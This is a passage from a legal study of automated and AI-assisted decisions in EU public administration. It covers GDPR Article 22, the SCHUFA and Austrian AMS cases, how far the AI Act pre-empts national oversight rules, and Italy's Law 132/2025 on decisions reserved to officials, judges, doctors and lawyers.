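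As Jančát explains, that older category covers only procedures in which officials establish the facts and a machine then issues the decision. German procedural law has no specific rules for the reverse arrangement, in which a machine makes a recommendation and an official decides. The fraud score in the benefits office works this way, as do most of the systems that worry people.

Latvia's definition took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies only to fines and similar penalties under its Administrative Liability Act. Under Article 303, a decision is automated if it rests solely on automated data processing and neither the person conducting the case nor anyone else "with decision-making authority" takes part. A speeding fine would still count as automated if a clerk's only role was to upload the camera's pictures.

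France uses a wider category. Its rules on individual administrative decisions based on algorithmic processing cover both fully and partly automated decisions. According to Jančát, the authority's main duties are to tell people in the notice that it used an algorithm and, on request, to explain how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and how it weighted them in their case. Parcoursup, the national university application system, is a partly automated procedure of this kind.

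The table compares how each definition applies when software writes a refusal and an official signs it. The last column follows from the wording of each law and, for Article 22, from the case law and guidance discussed below.

| Law | What it covers | Is the signed refusal covered? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with serious effects, based solely on automated processing | Yes, if the official had no real influence |
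| Spain, Law 40/2015 | Acts performed entirely electronically, with no public employee directly involved | Probably not |
| Germany, procedural codes | Acts issued entirely by automatic means | No |
| Latvia, Administrative Liability Act | Penalties imposed without anyone who has authority to decide | Probably not |
| France, rules on algorithmic decisions | Individual decisions based wholly or partly on an algorithm | Yes |

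Under the Spanish, German and Latvian definitions, an office can stop a decision from counting as automated by involving an official. The claimant then loses any special safeguards for automated decisions and gets an official's signature in return. French law removes most of this incentive because the duty to inform people still applies when an official is involved. However, it does this by not trying to separate human from machine decisions, and it mainly gives the claimant information.

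### A score that the lender almost always follows

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and landlords. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA cited trade secrets and explained its method only in outline. It also argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

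On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, implementing or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not use the GDPR to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

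Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer welcome the ruling's intention but report a commentator's objection that it could weaken protection, because whether a human intervened is an objective question, whereas the strength of the machine's influence is uncertain and difficult to prove. Proof is indeed difficult, since a rejected applicant sees one refusal while the bank has the records of all the others. The Court also did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. But the older criterion was easy to apply largely because a bank could satisfy it just by having an employee forward the result.

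### A signature on a machine's draft

An official who signs 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Several countries would still regard these as human decisions under their own procedural law.

In Austria, according to Jančát, the courts do not accept a purely automated decision unless a special law provides for it, but they do accept a computer-produced decision if an authorised person approves its dispatch. In its 1987 reasoning, the Constitutional Court was stricter and required that the responsible authority actually be able to exercise decisive influence on the computer-supported process. Latvian scholars reach a similar result from a law that requires an authorised official to sign every official document. An automated system may generate the entire text, but the text remains a draft until the official signs it. Czech pension officials may use automated means to prepare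 decisions that carry a pre-printed stamp and the name of the official responsible.

These rules were written to ensure that an identifiable person or authority answers for each decision. A signature does that well, but it is poor evidence that anyone considered the case. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Their example was an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

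A signed refusal can therefore count as a human decision under Austrian or Latvian procedural law and as a solely automated one under the GDPR. The office then needs a law that authorises automated decisions and contains safeguards. It may well lack such a law, because the signature seemed to be enough under national law.

### Job-seekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that estimated each job-seeker's chances of finding work and placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The group was meant to guide decisions on support, such as training courses. Counsellors could move a person to a different group. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Monaco and Ferrari Zumbini, 2025) uses the system as a case study of what Article 22 means after the SCHUFA judgment.

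In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from the start of 2021, finding that the system lacked a sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that the counsellors had the final say. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that a formal final say was not enough, and that the lower court had to examine how strongly the counsellors' decisions would depend on the calculated chances.

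SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, whereas the AMS both calculated the chances and employed the counsellors. The Austrian ruling thus extends the reasoning to cases where one organisation does both, as when a benefits office scores its own claims. It also shows how awkward the test is to apply in advance, because the ban came before the planned nationwide launch and the court had to predict how counsellors would behave. Instructions and training materials can help with that prediction, but they describe what the employer wants, and counsellors with a full waiting room may not have time to do it.

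### A score that only selects people for inspection

Some systems only select cases for a person to decide. A tax authority may use a risk score to choose which businesses to inspect, after which an inspector examines the books and decides. Article 22 of the GDPR is hard to apply here because it is debatable whether an inspection affects someone as significantly as a refused loan, and the inspector may well rely on the books and ignore the score.

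The Slovak Constitutional Court took a different approach in its judgment PL. ÚS 25/2019 of 10 November 2021. As Jančát reports, the case concerned an automated assessment of the risk that individual entrepreneurs posed to the tax authorities. The court found the assessment unconstitutional because it had no legal basis, and it did not matter whether the result was a decision or inaction by the authority. The Slovak constitution allows state bodies to act only in the manner that a law establishes.

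Requiring a legal basis avoids the argument over what a decision is and also covers people whom the software passes over. But parliament can supply a missing legal basis by passing a law, and the requirement does not guarantee that a person will look at anyone's case. It also does not bind private companies such as SCHUFA.

For the benefits office, the selection itself may be the more serious problem. If a handler opens a flagged file within two days, few people would call the delay a significant effect. If the handler takes six weeks, the software has in practice suspended someone's income without any human involvement, however carefully the handler later reviews the file.

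### When is a human more than a token?

If any human contribution takes a decision outside Article 22, an employer or an office can avoid the prohibition by having someone click through the software's decisions for a few minutes. The person affected is then worse off than under full automation. The same software produces the decision, but they no longer have a right to human intervention because a human has already formally intervened.

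Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the weakness by looking at what causes an output. They compare a human in the loop to a gate that every decision must pass, and a human on the loop to a switch. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is a gate, however little thought they give it. Baum and Laux argue that such a gate satisfies the wording of Article 22. They are right, but the SCHUFA judgment and the 2018 guidelines have made it much riskier for an office to rely on that wording.

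The alternative is to require meaningful human involvement. Proposed tests for this mostly consider whether the person has authority, information and time, and whether they actually depart from the system's output. The 2018 guidelines require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and expect them to consider all the relevant data. Baum and Laux similarly list capacity, information and authority as conditions for any human role to be effective.

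Authority is the easiest to check on paper. In the benefits office, one could check whether a handler must give a written justification to clear a flagged claim but not to confirm the flag. A handler who sees only the score and the claimant's name lacks the information to disagree with the score on any rational basis. Neither the guidelines nor Article 22 sets a minimum time, but the handler with 72 seconds per draft cannot read a medical report, even if the office's rules allow it.

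How often handlers depart from the software's output looks like the most objective measure, but it can be interpreted only alongside an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If the software is right about 99 claims in 100, a perfect handler will overrule it once in 100 claims, as often as a careless one who disagrees at random 1% of the time. Reliance in "almost all cases" was an important fact in the SCHUFA case, and a complete absence of departures over thousands of cases is still a good reason to investigate, because very few fraud scores are that accurate.

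No single test is enough. Time is probably the most neglected of the four, and an office under pressure to save money will cut it first. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that German officials who work with recommendation software may stop using their legal discretion and accept the software's suggestions uncritically. Such officials might easily pass the tests of authority and information.

Article 14 of the AI Act instead concerns whether a person can effectively oversee the system, regardless of whether anyone takes part in each decision. An office can therefore satisfy one law and break the other. Suppose a handler at one benefits office signs every refusal in 30 seconds, without training or access to the file. On a purely formal reading, Article 22 does not apply, yet the oversight is plainly inadequate. At another office, software refuses claims overnight, while a well-trained supervisor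 watches for unusual patterns, reads a sample and reverses mistakes. That may be good oversight under Article 14, but the refusals are solely automated, so the office needs a national law that permits them.

Radtke sees the two laws as complementary. The GDPR lets people reject a machine's decision and demand a human one, while the AI Act accepts such decisions and tries to improve them. Radtke also suggests that a system will often fall outside the high-risk category if a human intervenes in every decision. This is more doubtful, because the Commission's welfare examples treat fraud scoring as high-risk even though a person takes over each flagged claim. On the Commission's view, an office that adds a handler to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR must still ensure, from December 2027, that the handler is competent and has the authority to disagree.

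## How much room the AI Act leaves for stricter national rules

The AI Act may prevent a member state from passing a stricter law, such as one requiring a trained case handler to make every decision to refuse sickness benefit. Where EU rules fully harmonise a field, member states may neither weaken nor tighten them, and national courts must disregard any national rule that conflicts with them. Lawyers call this pre-emption. The Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled yet on how far the AI Act pre-empts national law. For now, the best evidence comes from the Act's text, which scholars read in different ways, and from a dispute between the European Commission and Italy over an Italian AI bill.

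### The case against national oversight duties

The argument that member states may not add oversight duties of their own has four premises:

1. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets it replace differing national rules with common ones so that the internal market works better.
2. The Act fully harmonises the rules on selling and using AI systems.
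3. Recital 1 bars member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to.
4. A duty to keep a human deciding restricts the use of AI.

A member state could then impose such a duty only where the Act explicitly allows it. This would affect far more than fraud scores. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, describes the Act as occupying virtually the whole field of AI policy while imposing substantive duties for only a fraction of AI systems. For example, a benefits office's spam filter is an AI system under the Act's definition but is not high-risk. On this reading, the EU does not require anyone to supervise the filter, and member states may not require it either.

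### The internal-market power

The European Parliament and Council's *Regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), the Italian text of the Act as adopted, gives Articles 16 and 114 TFEU as its legal bases. Article 16, on data protection, supports only a few rules on biometrics and policing, while Article 114 supports the rest. According to recital 3 (English text in SpringLex, 2024), the Act prevents national divergences by "laying down uniform obligations for operators".

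Baldini (2025), in *I confini del diritto dell'Unione nella regolazione dell'IA*, expects the Court of Justice to give this basis a lot of weight, because it interprets EU laws in the light of the treaty article behind them, as it did with data protection law. The EU's 1995 data protection directive rested on the predecessor of Article 114, and the Court often read it as a market law. After the Lisbon Treaty gave data protection its own basis in Article 16, the Court became much more protective, as in its 2014 judgment against Google on search results. Baldini thinks the Court will treat the AI Act as it treated the directive before Lisbon.

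But the internal-market power does not require full harmonisation. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms rests on the predecessor of Article 114 TFEU, and it expressly allows member states to protect consumers more strictly. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues that the EU now uses Article 114 to build a regulated market that incorporates fundamental rights. This could hinder a state that wants to protect claimants, even though it gives weight to rights. If the Act already balances rights against trade, a company can argue that any national addition upsets the balance.

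### Full or selective harmonisation

Article 1 of the Act sets out harmonised rules for both the sale and use of AI systems, and the Commission listed preventing unilateral national action as an aim in its impact assessment. Baldini still doubts that the Act harmonises everything it covers. EU product laws usually regulate only sale and place no duties on users, so there is little precedent for a law that regulates both sale and use.

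Baldini reads the Act as setting the same conditions throughout the EU for putting an AI system on the market, whatever its risk. The Act also harmonises the transparency duties in Article 50, such as those on deepfakes, although Article 50(6) lets member states add transparency duties for deployers of the systems Article 50 covers. Member states can regulate other aspects of use, provided their rules respect the free movement of goods and services.

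Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, also distinguishes between providers and deployers. The Act sets both the minimum and the maximum requirements for providers, but public deployers may assess the effects on fundamental rights more thoroughly than Article 27 demands. For example, they may assess a spam filter, which Article 27 does not cover, if they fear that it will discard emails from people in a mental health crisis. Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, likewise describes the Act as setting minimum rules and safeguards for public administrations. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, considers the harmonisation neither strictly minimum nor strictly maximum, because the Act leaves member states several areas in which to act.

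Article 26(3) is the most useful provision for human oversight, because under it the deployer's oversight duties do not affect its other duties under national law. It keeps those other duties in force but does not say that states may create new ones about AI oversight. Article 26(10) explicitly lets states adopt stricter rules on biometric searches of recorded material, and a software company's lawyer would argue that the difference in wording is deliberate. Article 26(3) also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff, which a national staffing rule would limit.

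The postponement of the high-risk rules has made the disagreement more pressing. Article 1 has applied since February 2025, while the oversight duties for fraud scores start in December 2027. If the Act already governs this area exclusively, an office can run its fraud score until then without any oversight duty under the Act, and parliament cannot impose a national one. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this, but the argument from full harmonisation seems to lead to it.

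### What recital 1 can do

Recital 1 rules out national limits on developing, selling or using AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". No article of the Act repeats these words. Recitals do not bind by themselves, so a court would have to find the prohibition in the articles or in the treaty rules on free movement.

The articles give the recital some support. Several expressly permit stricter national laws, and these permissions would be pointless if member states were free to be stricter anyway. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes write unnecessary permissions to reassure a worried government.

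Recital 63, however, states that a system's high-risk classification does not mean that its use is lawful under national law that is compatible with EU law. This assumes that some national laws will forbid uses that the AI Act tolerates. Recital 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Omnibus digitale sull'IA* (2026), the Italian text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, also asks authorities to avoid overlaps when they enforce sectoral and national laws. This assumes that such laws exist but does not settle how strict they may be.

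### Rules about AI and rules about decisions

Even if recital 1 has full force, a rule on who may refuse a claim is not obviously a restriction on AI. Orlando (2025), in *Sugli inviti rivolti dalla Commissione europea all'Italia di modificare il d.d.l*, distinguishes using an AI system, which means running it, from using its output, which covers anything people then do with the result. In the benefits office, calculating the fraud score uses the system, while refusing the claim because of the score uses the output. Orlando argues that the EU has no general competence to legislate on the use of output. On this view, a national rule that only a handler may refuse claims would govern administrative decisions, like a rule that a refusal must be in writing.

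The distinction between running AI software and acting on its output works best when a person reviews the score before issuing a refusal. If the software issues the refusal itself, running it and acting on its output are the same event. The EU has also legislated on outputs in particular cases, for example by banning adverse police decisions based solely on a biometric search. Burelli adds that the Act is horizontal, meaning it applies to AI in every sector it does not expressly exclude. A state therefore cannot avoid the Act just by placing a rule in its court code or health law.

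Gill-Pedro reaches a similar result to Orlando's from the case law on trade in goods. In its 1993 *Keck* judgment, the Court of Justice held that national rules on how shops sell goods, such as opening hours, generally do not restrict free movement if they affect domestic and imported goods equally. Gill-Pedro compares a public body's decision not to use an AI system to such a rule. No company has a right to have its software used, just as Swedish meat producers have no right to stop a university canteen from serving more vegetarian food. But the argument applies to individual choices, and Gill-Pedro excludes complete bans on use from it. One benefits office may therefore decline to use the fraud score, but a statute that forbids every office to use one is much harder to defend.

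A restriction on use can still be lawful if the state justifies it. In 2009 the Court upheld an Italian ban on towing trailers behind motorcycles. The ban restricted trade, since few people buy a trailer they may not use, but the Court accepted it for reasons of road safety. Baldini would apply the same test to national rules on the use of AI. The state must show that its rule serves a recognised public interest such as fundamental rights, that it works, and that nothing less restrictive would be enough. The state might struggle to show that a rule on human decisions works, because it would need evidence that its officials correct mistakes.

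These objections offer little support for a national rule on how software must be built, but they are a good defence of a rule on how officials reach decisions. A rule on how officials must supervise a high-risk system falls between the two, and a parliament interested in human oversight is most likely to want that kind of rule.

### The openings in the text

However the Act is read, it leaves some fields open to national law, the widest of which is labour law. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce rules that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI, and lets them encourage collective agreements that do the same. A recital in the edition by artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the Act should not affect national labour law on working conditions or on the relationship between employers and workers, as long as that law complies with EU law. The article helps a case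 handler whose employer uses software to measure their output, but it does not directly help a claimant. National labour rules already build on the article.

Member states also remain responsible for national security. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a state may require an intelligence officer to confirm every alert from such a system, or require no human oversight at all. The Act does apply if police use the same software to investigate burglaries.

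For the benefits office, the most important room for stricter national rules is in data protection law, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. Under Article 22, the office in practice needs a national law to automate refusals, so parliament can keep a human in the decision by not passing one. If parliament does authorise automation, it must include safeguards, which can include having a handler review each refusal before it takes effect. The GDPR also allows further national conditions on processing health data, and an office that pays sickness benefit holds a lot of it. These rules help little when a handler already has real influence on the decision and parliament only wants the handler to be better trained or less rushed.

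The AI Act explicitly lets member states pass stricter laws on biometric identification, covering both real-time use (Article 5(5)) and searches of recorded material (Article 26(10)). Under Article 5(5), police may use real-time face recognition in public places only if national law authorises it within the Act's limits. A state could require a third reviewer for each match or refuse to allow the technology.

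By contrast, Article 14(5) allows weaker national rules. National law can exempt police and border authorities from the requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. One member state could therefore require three people to confirm a match at the border while its neighbour requires one.

Outside these fields, a state can ask the Commission to approve a stricter rule under Article 114 TFEU. To introduce a new rule, the state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and the rule must address a problem specific to that state. An oversight rule for benefit claims is unlikely to qualify.

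### Italy's bill and the Commission's opinion

Italy tested these limits with a general AI bill, which its government drew up in April 2024, shortly before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. The bill included restrictions on AI in medicine, the professions and the courts. Italy notified the Commission of the bill because a 2015 EU directive obliges member states to send it draft technical rules and wait at least three months before adopting them.

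The Commission replied with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814. The law firm Hogan Lovells dates it to 5 November 2024 in *AI Legislation*, while Burelli gives 4 November. In such an opinion, which is not a judgment, the Commission warns that it may bring infringement proceedings if the government ignores its objections in the final law (Agrati, 2025).

Accounts of the opinion differ on how much it covered. Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission criticised virtually every key point of the bill, from its definitions to its penalties. Burelli, citing the record of a sitting of the Italian Chamber of Deputies, reports that the opinion concerned only two provisions: a preference for data centres in Italy and labelling duties for AI-generated content. Orlando describes three "invitations" to amend the rules on health, the professions and the courts. The accounts most likely differ because the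 Commission combined formal objections to the technical rules with less formal comments on the rest. If so, it asked Italy to relax its rules on human decision-making but did not formally contest them.

The Commission wanted Italy to remove restrictions on professionals' use of AI systems that are not high-risk. A lawyer's contract-search tool or an architect's drawing assistant will usually fall outside the high-risk list, so the Act sets no oversight duties for it. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission based its argument on proportionality under the Act's risk-based approach. This argument is a strong form of pre-emption because it treats the absence of an EU duty as a choice that member states must respect. Orlando calls the Commission's requests unfounded, arguing that what a lawyer does with a system's output is not for the EU to regulate in general.

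The Italian bill allowed courts to use AI only for organising and simplifying judicial work and for legal research. The Commission asked Italy to allow AI in the judiciary as long as it did not harm fundamental rights. Burelli also found the bill broader than the Act, whose high-risk list includes only judicial AI systems that help to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case.

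The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025. ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), a law firm's analysis from the next day, found that the Senate had corrected the definitions but apparently ignored the Commission's other concerns. The bill received final approval on 17 September and took effect as Law 132/2025 on 10 October. The table compares the draft with the enacted law. Its sources for the draft are Burelli, Hogan Lovells, the government's text in *ddl intelligenza artificiale* (2024) and DLA Piper's *The Italian bill on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its sources for the enacted law are Baldini, JD Supra's *AI Watch* and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #29*.

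| Subject | Draft | Commission's request | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Italy's own | Use those of the AI Act | Refers to the AI Act |
| Professions | AI for support tasks only, and clients must know | No limits on systems that are not high-risk | No reliance on AI alone, whatever the risk level, and clients must know |
| Health | Patients learn of the AI, its benefits and its logic | Information on the use of AI only | Patients learn that AI is in use |
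| Courts | AI for organisation and research only | Allow AI if fundamental rights are safe | Judges alone decide, with AI in support |
| Supervisors | Two government agencies | Independent authorities | The same two agencies |

Italy made concessions on terminology, including a slight change to the opening list of principles. The draft applied these principles to AI systems and "models", while the *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) applies them to AI systems and "general-purpose" models, which is the AI Act's term. Italy also narrowed what doctors must tell patients. It conceded much less on who makes decisions, keeping the limits on lawyers' and judges' use of AI.

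Baldini considers the ban on professionals relying on AI alone compatible with the AI Act, because the ban regulates use and imposes no transparency duty, though it must still pass the free-movement test. The duty to inform clients is more vulnerable, even though it demands less of professionals. It applies to systems of every risk level, so the permission in Article 50(6) does not cover it, and Baldini doubts that protecting fundamental rights could justify it. Baldini sees the same risk for France's much older duty to disclose the use of algorithms in administrative decisions.

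### Article 3(5) of the Italian law

Parliament also added Article 3(5), which seems designed to answer the Commission. Under this clause, Law 132/2025 creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. The law's general principles, as Freshfields summarises them, call for human oversight and the ability to intervene throughout the life of any AI system, not only high-risk ones. Read with Article 3(5), however, they do not oblige a company to appoint a supervisor for, for instance, a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

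Commentators disagree about how much Italy's AI law adds to the AI Act. Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025) concludes that the law introduces no new obligations and only complements the Act on matters that the Act delegates to member states. Burelli, who examined parts of the earlier bill, had already called them superfluous, even if Italy removed every conflict with EU law. By contrast, ADVANT Nctm's *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* describes the law's aim as stronger protection in certain sectors. Freshfields accepts that the general principles add no compliance duties but lists sector rules that do add something, such as duties towards workers and patients and parental consent for children under 14. Freshfields considers it unclear whether companies could challenge such rules as contrary to EU law.

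If a tax adviser drafts letters to clients with an AI system, Article 13 of the Italian law requires the adviser to tell them, while the AI Act generally does not. Applied literally, Article 3(5) would cancel this duty, but courts are reluctant to read one article of a statute as making another pointless. More plausibly, Article 3(5) excludes only extra duties of the kind that the Act places on providers and deployers as such, like technical documentation or the appointment of overseers, and leaves in place the duties that people owe as lawyers, doctors or judges. This is close to Orlando's distinction between running a system and using its output.

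The clause cannot protect the law before the Court of Justice, which judges a national rule by its effect and is not bound by parliament's description of it. It could be more useful in an Italian court, where a deployer can argue that an ambiguous sector rule should be read as adding nothing to the Act. According to BioDiritto's *Italy Law No. 1146 2025*, a similar limit applies to the government when it writes the decrees on AI training data that the law provides for.

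### Four rules for the benefits office

Suppose a parliament is considering four rules for the office that scores sickness-benefit claims for fraud. No court has ruled on any of these rules, so the classification is based on the text of the Act and the arguments above.

| National rule | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud-scoring systems sold in the country must hide the score until the handler has recorded a first opinion | Barred | The Act fully harmonises design duties for providers |
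| A case handler must take every decision to refuse benefit | Allowed | Under the GDPR, parliament need not authorise automated refusals |
| Two trained officials must check each flagged claim, at no more than 40 claims a day each | Doubtful | It adds to the deployer's oversight duties in Article 26 |
| The office may not penalise handlers for overruling the score | Allowed | It protects workers under Article 2(11) |

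The rule conflicts with EU law even though hiding the score may be a sensible precaution against automation bias. A company whose product satisfied Article 14 would have to build a separate version for one country, which is the kind of obstacle that Article 114 TFEU exists to remove. The office can still ask for the feature when it buys software, because it does not have to buy a system that lacks it. But if parliament required every public body to demand the feature, a supplier could object that the state had disguised a product rule as a purchasing preference.

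The rule on refusals is safe mainly because the GDPR supports it, so its defenders do not have to win the argument about full harmonisation. It also lets the office keep using the score. A stricter rule barring handlers from seeing any score would restrict the use of a system that the AI Act permits, and the state would have to justify it as Italy justified its ban on trailers.

The two-person check is the hardest to classify. Article 26(3) can be cited on either side, because it preserves national duties but also protects the office's freedom to organise its staff. Opponents can also argue that lawmakers considered the idea and confined it to biometric identification, the only field in which the Act requires two people. Parliament would have a better chance of defending the check if it required two officials for every suspected fraud, whether the suspicion came from software, a colleague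 or an anonymous letter. The rule would then be part of ordinary administrative procedure and would not single out AI.

The protection for handlers could also help claimants, since a handler who does not fear a bad appraisal is freer to clear a flagged claim. But Article 2(11) covers only workers' rights, so Parliament could not use it to give claimants a right to a human decision, even if the handlers' union supported one.

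## Decisions that national law reserves to a human

A reserved decision is one that the law requires a human to make, however much a machine helps. This is a stricter requirement than human oversight. An office whose software refuses claims overnight can satisfy the AI Act if a trained supervisor reverses mistakes the next morning. But if national law reserves refusals to a case handler, the office breaks that law when the software sends its first refusal, even if the supervisor later corrects every error.

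Reserved decisions also differ from the human intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees for some automated decisions. Claimants have to ask for that intervention, and they can consent to automation. A rule that only a handler may refuse a claim applies even to claimants who would accept a decision made by software. The rule leaves open how far the handler may rely on the software, and national laws treat that question very differently for officials, judges, doctors and lawyers.

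### Public administration in Italy

Italian courts ruled on this before parliament legislated, in disputes over an algorithm that assigned teachers to state schools. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, trace how the case law changed. The regional administrative court in Lazio rejected the algorithm, holding that no algorithm could ever provide the guarantees in Italy's general law on administrative procedure.

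The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, disagreed. In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019, it accepted full automation of "serial or standardised procedures" that rest on certain, verifiable data and involve no discretion. People's role is to write the rules beforehand. But a court must be able to examine every part of the automated process, and the judge may be the first person to make the assessment that the machine made. The Lazio court repeated its objection in September 2019.

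Judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019 set three conditions for algorithmic decisions:

- Transparency. The authority must explain the algorithm so that an ordinary citizen can follow its logic, and must also give access to the source code.
- Non-exclusivity. A decision may not rest on the algorithm alone, so an official must be able to check the result and either validate or refute it.
- Non-discrimination. The authority must correct whatever makes the data inaccurate, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects.

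As Galetta and D'Ancona describe it, the second condition requires the authority to select and verify the algorithm in advance and to keep testing and refining it. This is looser than a reserved decision, because an official could do all of it without looking at any teacher's placement. Together, the two judgments come closer to requiring good oversight than to requiring a human decision in each case.

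Article 14 of Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law, is stricter. Public bodies may use AI only to support their work. A person remains solely responsible for each measure or procedure, and the use of AI must respect that person's "autonomy and decision-making power". Public bodies must also let people know how the AI works, keep its use traceable, and take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use it responsibly. Galetta and D'Ancona think the article codifies the principle of non-exclusivity. That seems to understate the change, because someone who tested the software has not exercised decision-making power over a later refusal.

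A handler in an Italian benefits office could therefore read the fraud score, an AI summary of the file and a draft letter, but would have to decide personally whether to refuse the claim. The article does not require the handler to open the original file, record a reason for agreeing with the score or spend a minimum amount of time on the claim.

The article applies only to AI, which the Italian law defines as the AI Act does. That definition covers systems that infer outputs from their inputs, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The teacher algorithm was probably software of the excluded kind, in which case the Council of State's looser conditions still apply to it. A claimant refused because of a fraud score might therefore have a right to a human decision if the score came from machine learning, but not if it came from a fixed formula.

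Italy's data protection authority has also intervened at an earlier stage. When the tax authority uses software to select taxpayers for possible fraud, qualified staff must carefully assess each person's overall position before summoning them. The data protection authority also penalised INPS, the national social security agency, for using software that gave workers' medical certificates a credibility score. That system closely resembles the fraud score in the benefits office. The tax rule would help a claimant more than a human signature on the final letter, because it requires someone to assess the claimant's case before the score has any consequences.

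### Judges

Under Article 15 of the Italian law, only the judge may decide what the law means and how it applies, what the facts and evidence show, and what the court orders. This covers the steps that lead to a ruling as well as the ruling itself, so a judge violates the article by letting software decide which of two witnesses is more credible, even if the judge writes the judgment personally.

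Courts may use AI to organise their services, to simplify judicial work and for ancillary administrative tasks. Until the AI Act applies in full, the Ministry of Justice authorises the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts. The permission to simplify judicial work is the weak point, because a summary of 3,000 pages of evidence simplifies the work but also determines which facts the judge is likely to notice. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, questions whether the law can govern the effect of algorithms on the courts, especially in criminal trials, and finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply it.

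The AI Act is much less strict about judicial decisions. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. The articles classify certain judicial AI systems as high-risk but permit them under the usual conditions. Italy has in effect made Recital 61 a binding rule and extended it beyond the final decision to the assessment of evidence.

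France has a narrower but stricter rule for court decisions. Under Article 47 of the 1978 data protection law, a court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may not be based on any automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For other decisions with serious effects, the same article follows the GDPR and prohibits only those based *solely* on automated processing, a word that does not appear in the rule on courts.

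A French judge deciding whether to release a prisoner early may not base the decision on a computed score of the prisoner's impulsiveness, even if the judge also relies on a psychiatrist's report and a long interview. Under the Italian article, the judge could probably read the score, as long as the judge alone assessed its worth. The French ban does not apply to software that searches case law or estimates compensation for a broken leg, because neither task involves evaluating anyone's personality.

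Article 5 of the AI Act similarly prohibits predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts. The French rule has no such exemption, and it covers conventional software as well as AI. But it is hard to enforce, because a judge swayed by a score can leave the score out of the written reasons.

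### Doctors

Article 7 of the Italian law allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to medical professionals. Patients have a right to be told that AI is being used, but not what it recommended. AI may not restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds, and the systems must be reliable and regularly checked and updated. This last duty presumably falls mainly on the hospital, since ward doctors are not in a position to update the software.

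Galetta and D'Ancona report that the Sant'Orsola hospital uses AI to detect lung nodules and breast abnormalities in scans. If the software marks a nodule that the radiologist thinks is only a blood vessel, the radiologist must decide, and Article 7 works as intended. It works less well when the software marks nothing, because the radiologist may glance at the scan and move on without consciously deciding anything. A missed tumour is more dangerous than a false alarm, but Article 7 does not require radiologists to read the scan before seeing the software's result.

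France's bioethics law of 2 August 2021 added Article L. 4001-3, commonly known as the "human guarantee", to the public health code. The article covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from large amounts of data. A health professional who decides to use such a device for prevention, diagnosis or care must make sure that the patient has been told about it and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation. The professionals involved must know that the device is in use and have access to the patient data it processed and to its results. The designers must make sure that users can understand how the algorithm works.

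Despite its name, the French article only assumes that a doctor takes the final decision and does not explicitly require it. It refers to a professional who decides to use the device, and French medical ethics rules already make doctors responsible for their own decisions. French law entitles patients to more information about the result than Italian law does, and it gives doctors material they can use to question that result. The Italian article states more clearly who decides, but provides that person with less information for the decision.

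### Lawyers and other professionals

Article 13 of Law 132/2025 covers the "intellectual professions", such as law, accountancy and architecture. Professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must predominate in the service they provide. They must also tell the client about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language.

A lawyer can therefore let AI search case law or produce a first draft of a contract, but must work out the advice personally and tell the client about the software. The article gives no way to measure whether human work predominates. If software drafts a 40-page contract in one minute and the lawyer spends three hours correcting it, the lawyer's work predominates when measured by time, but the software's does when measured by number of words. A better test is whether the lawyer formed an independent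 view of what the client needed, although a disciplinary board would find that harder to check.

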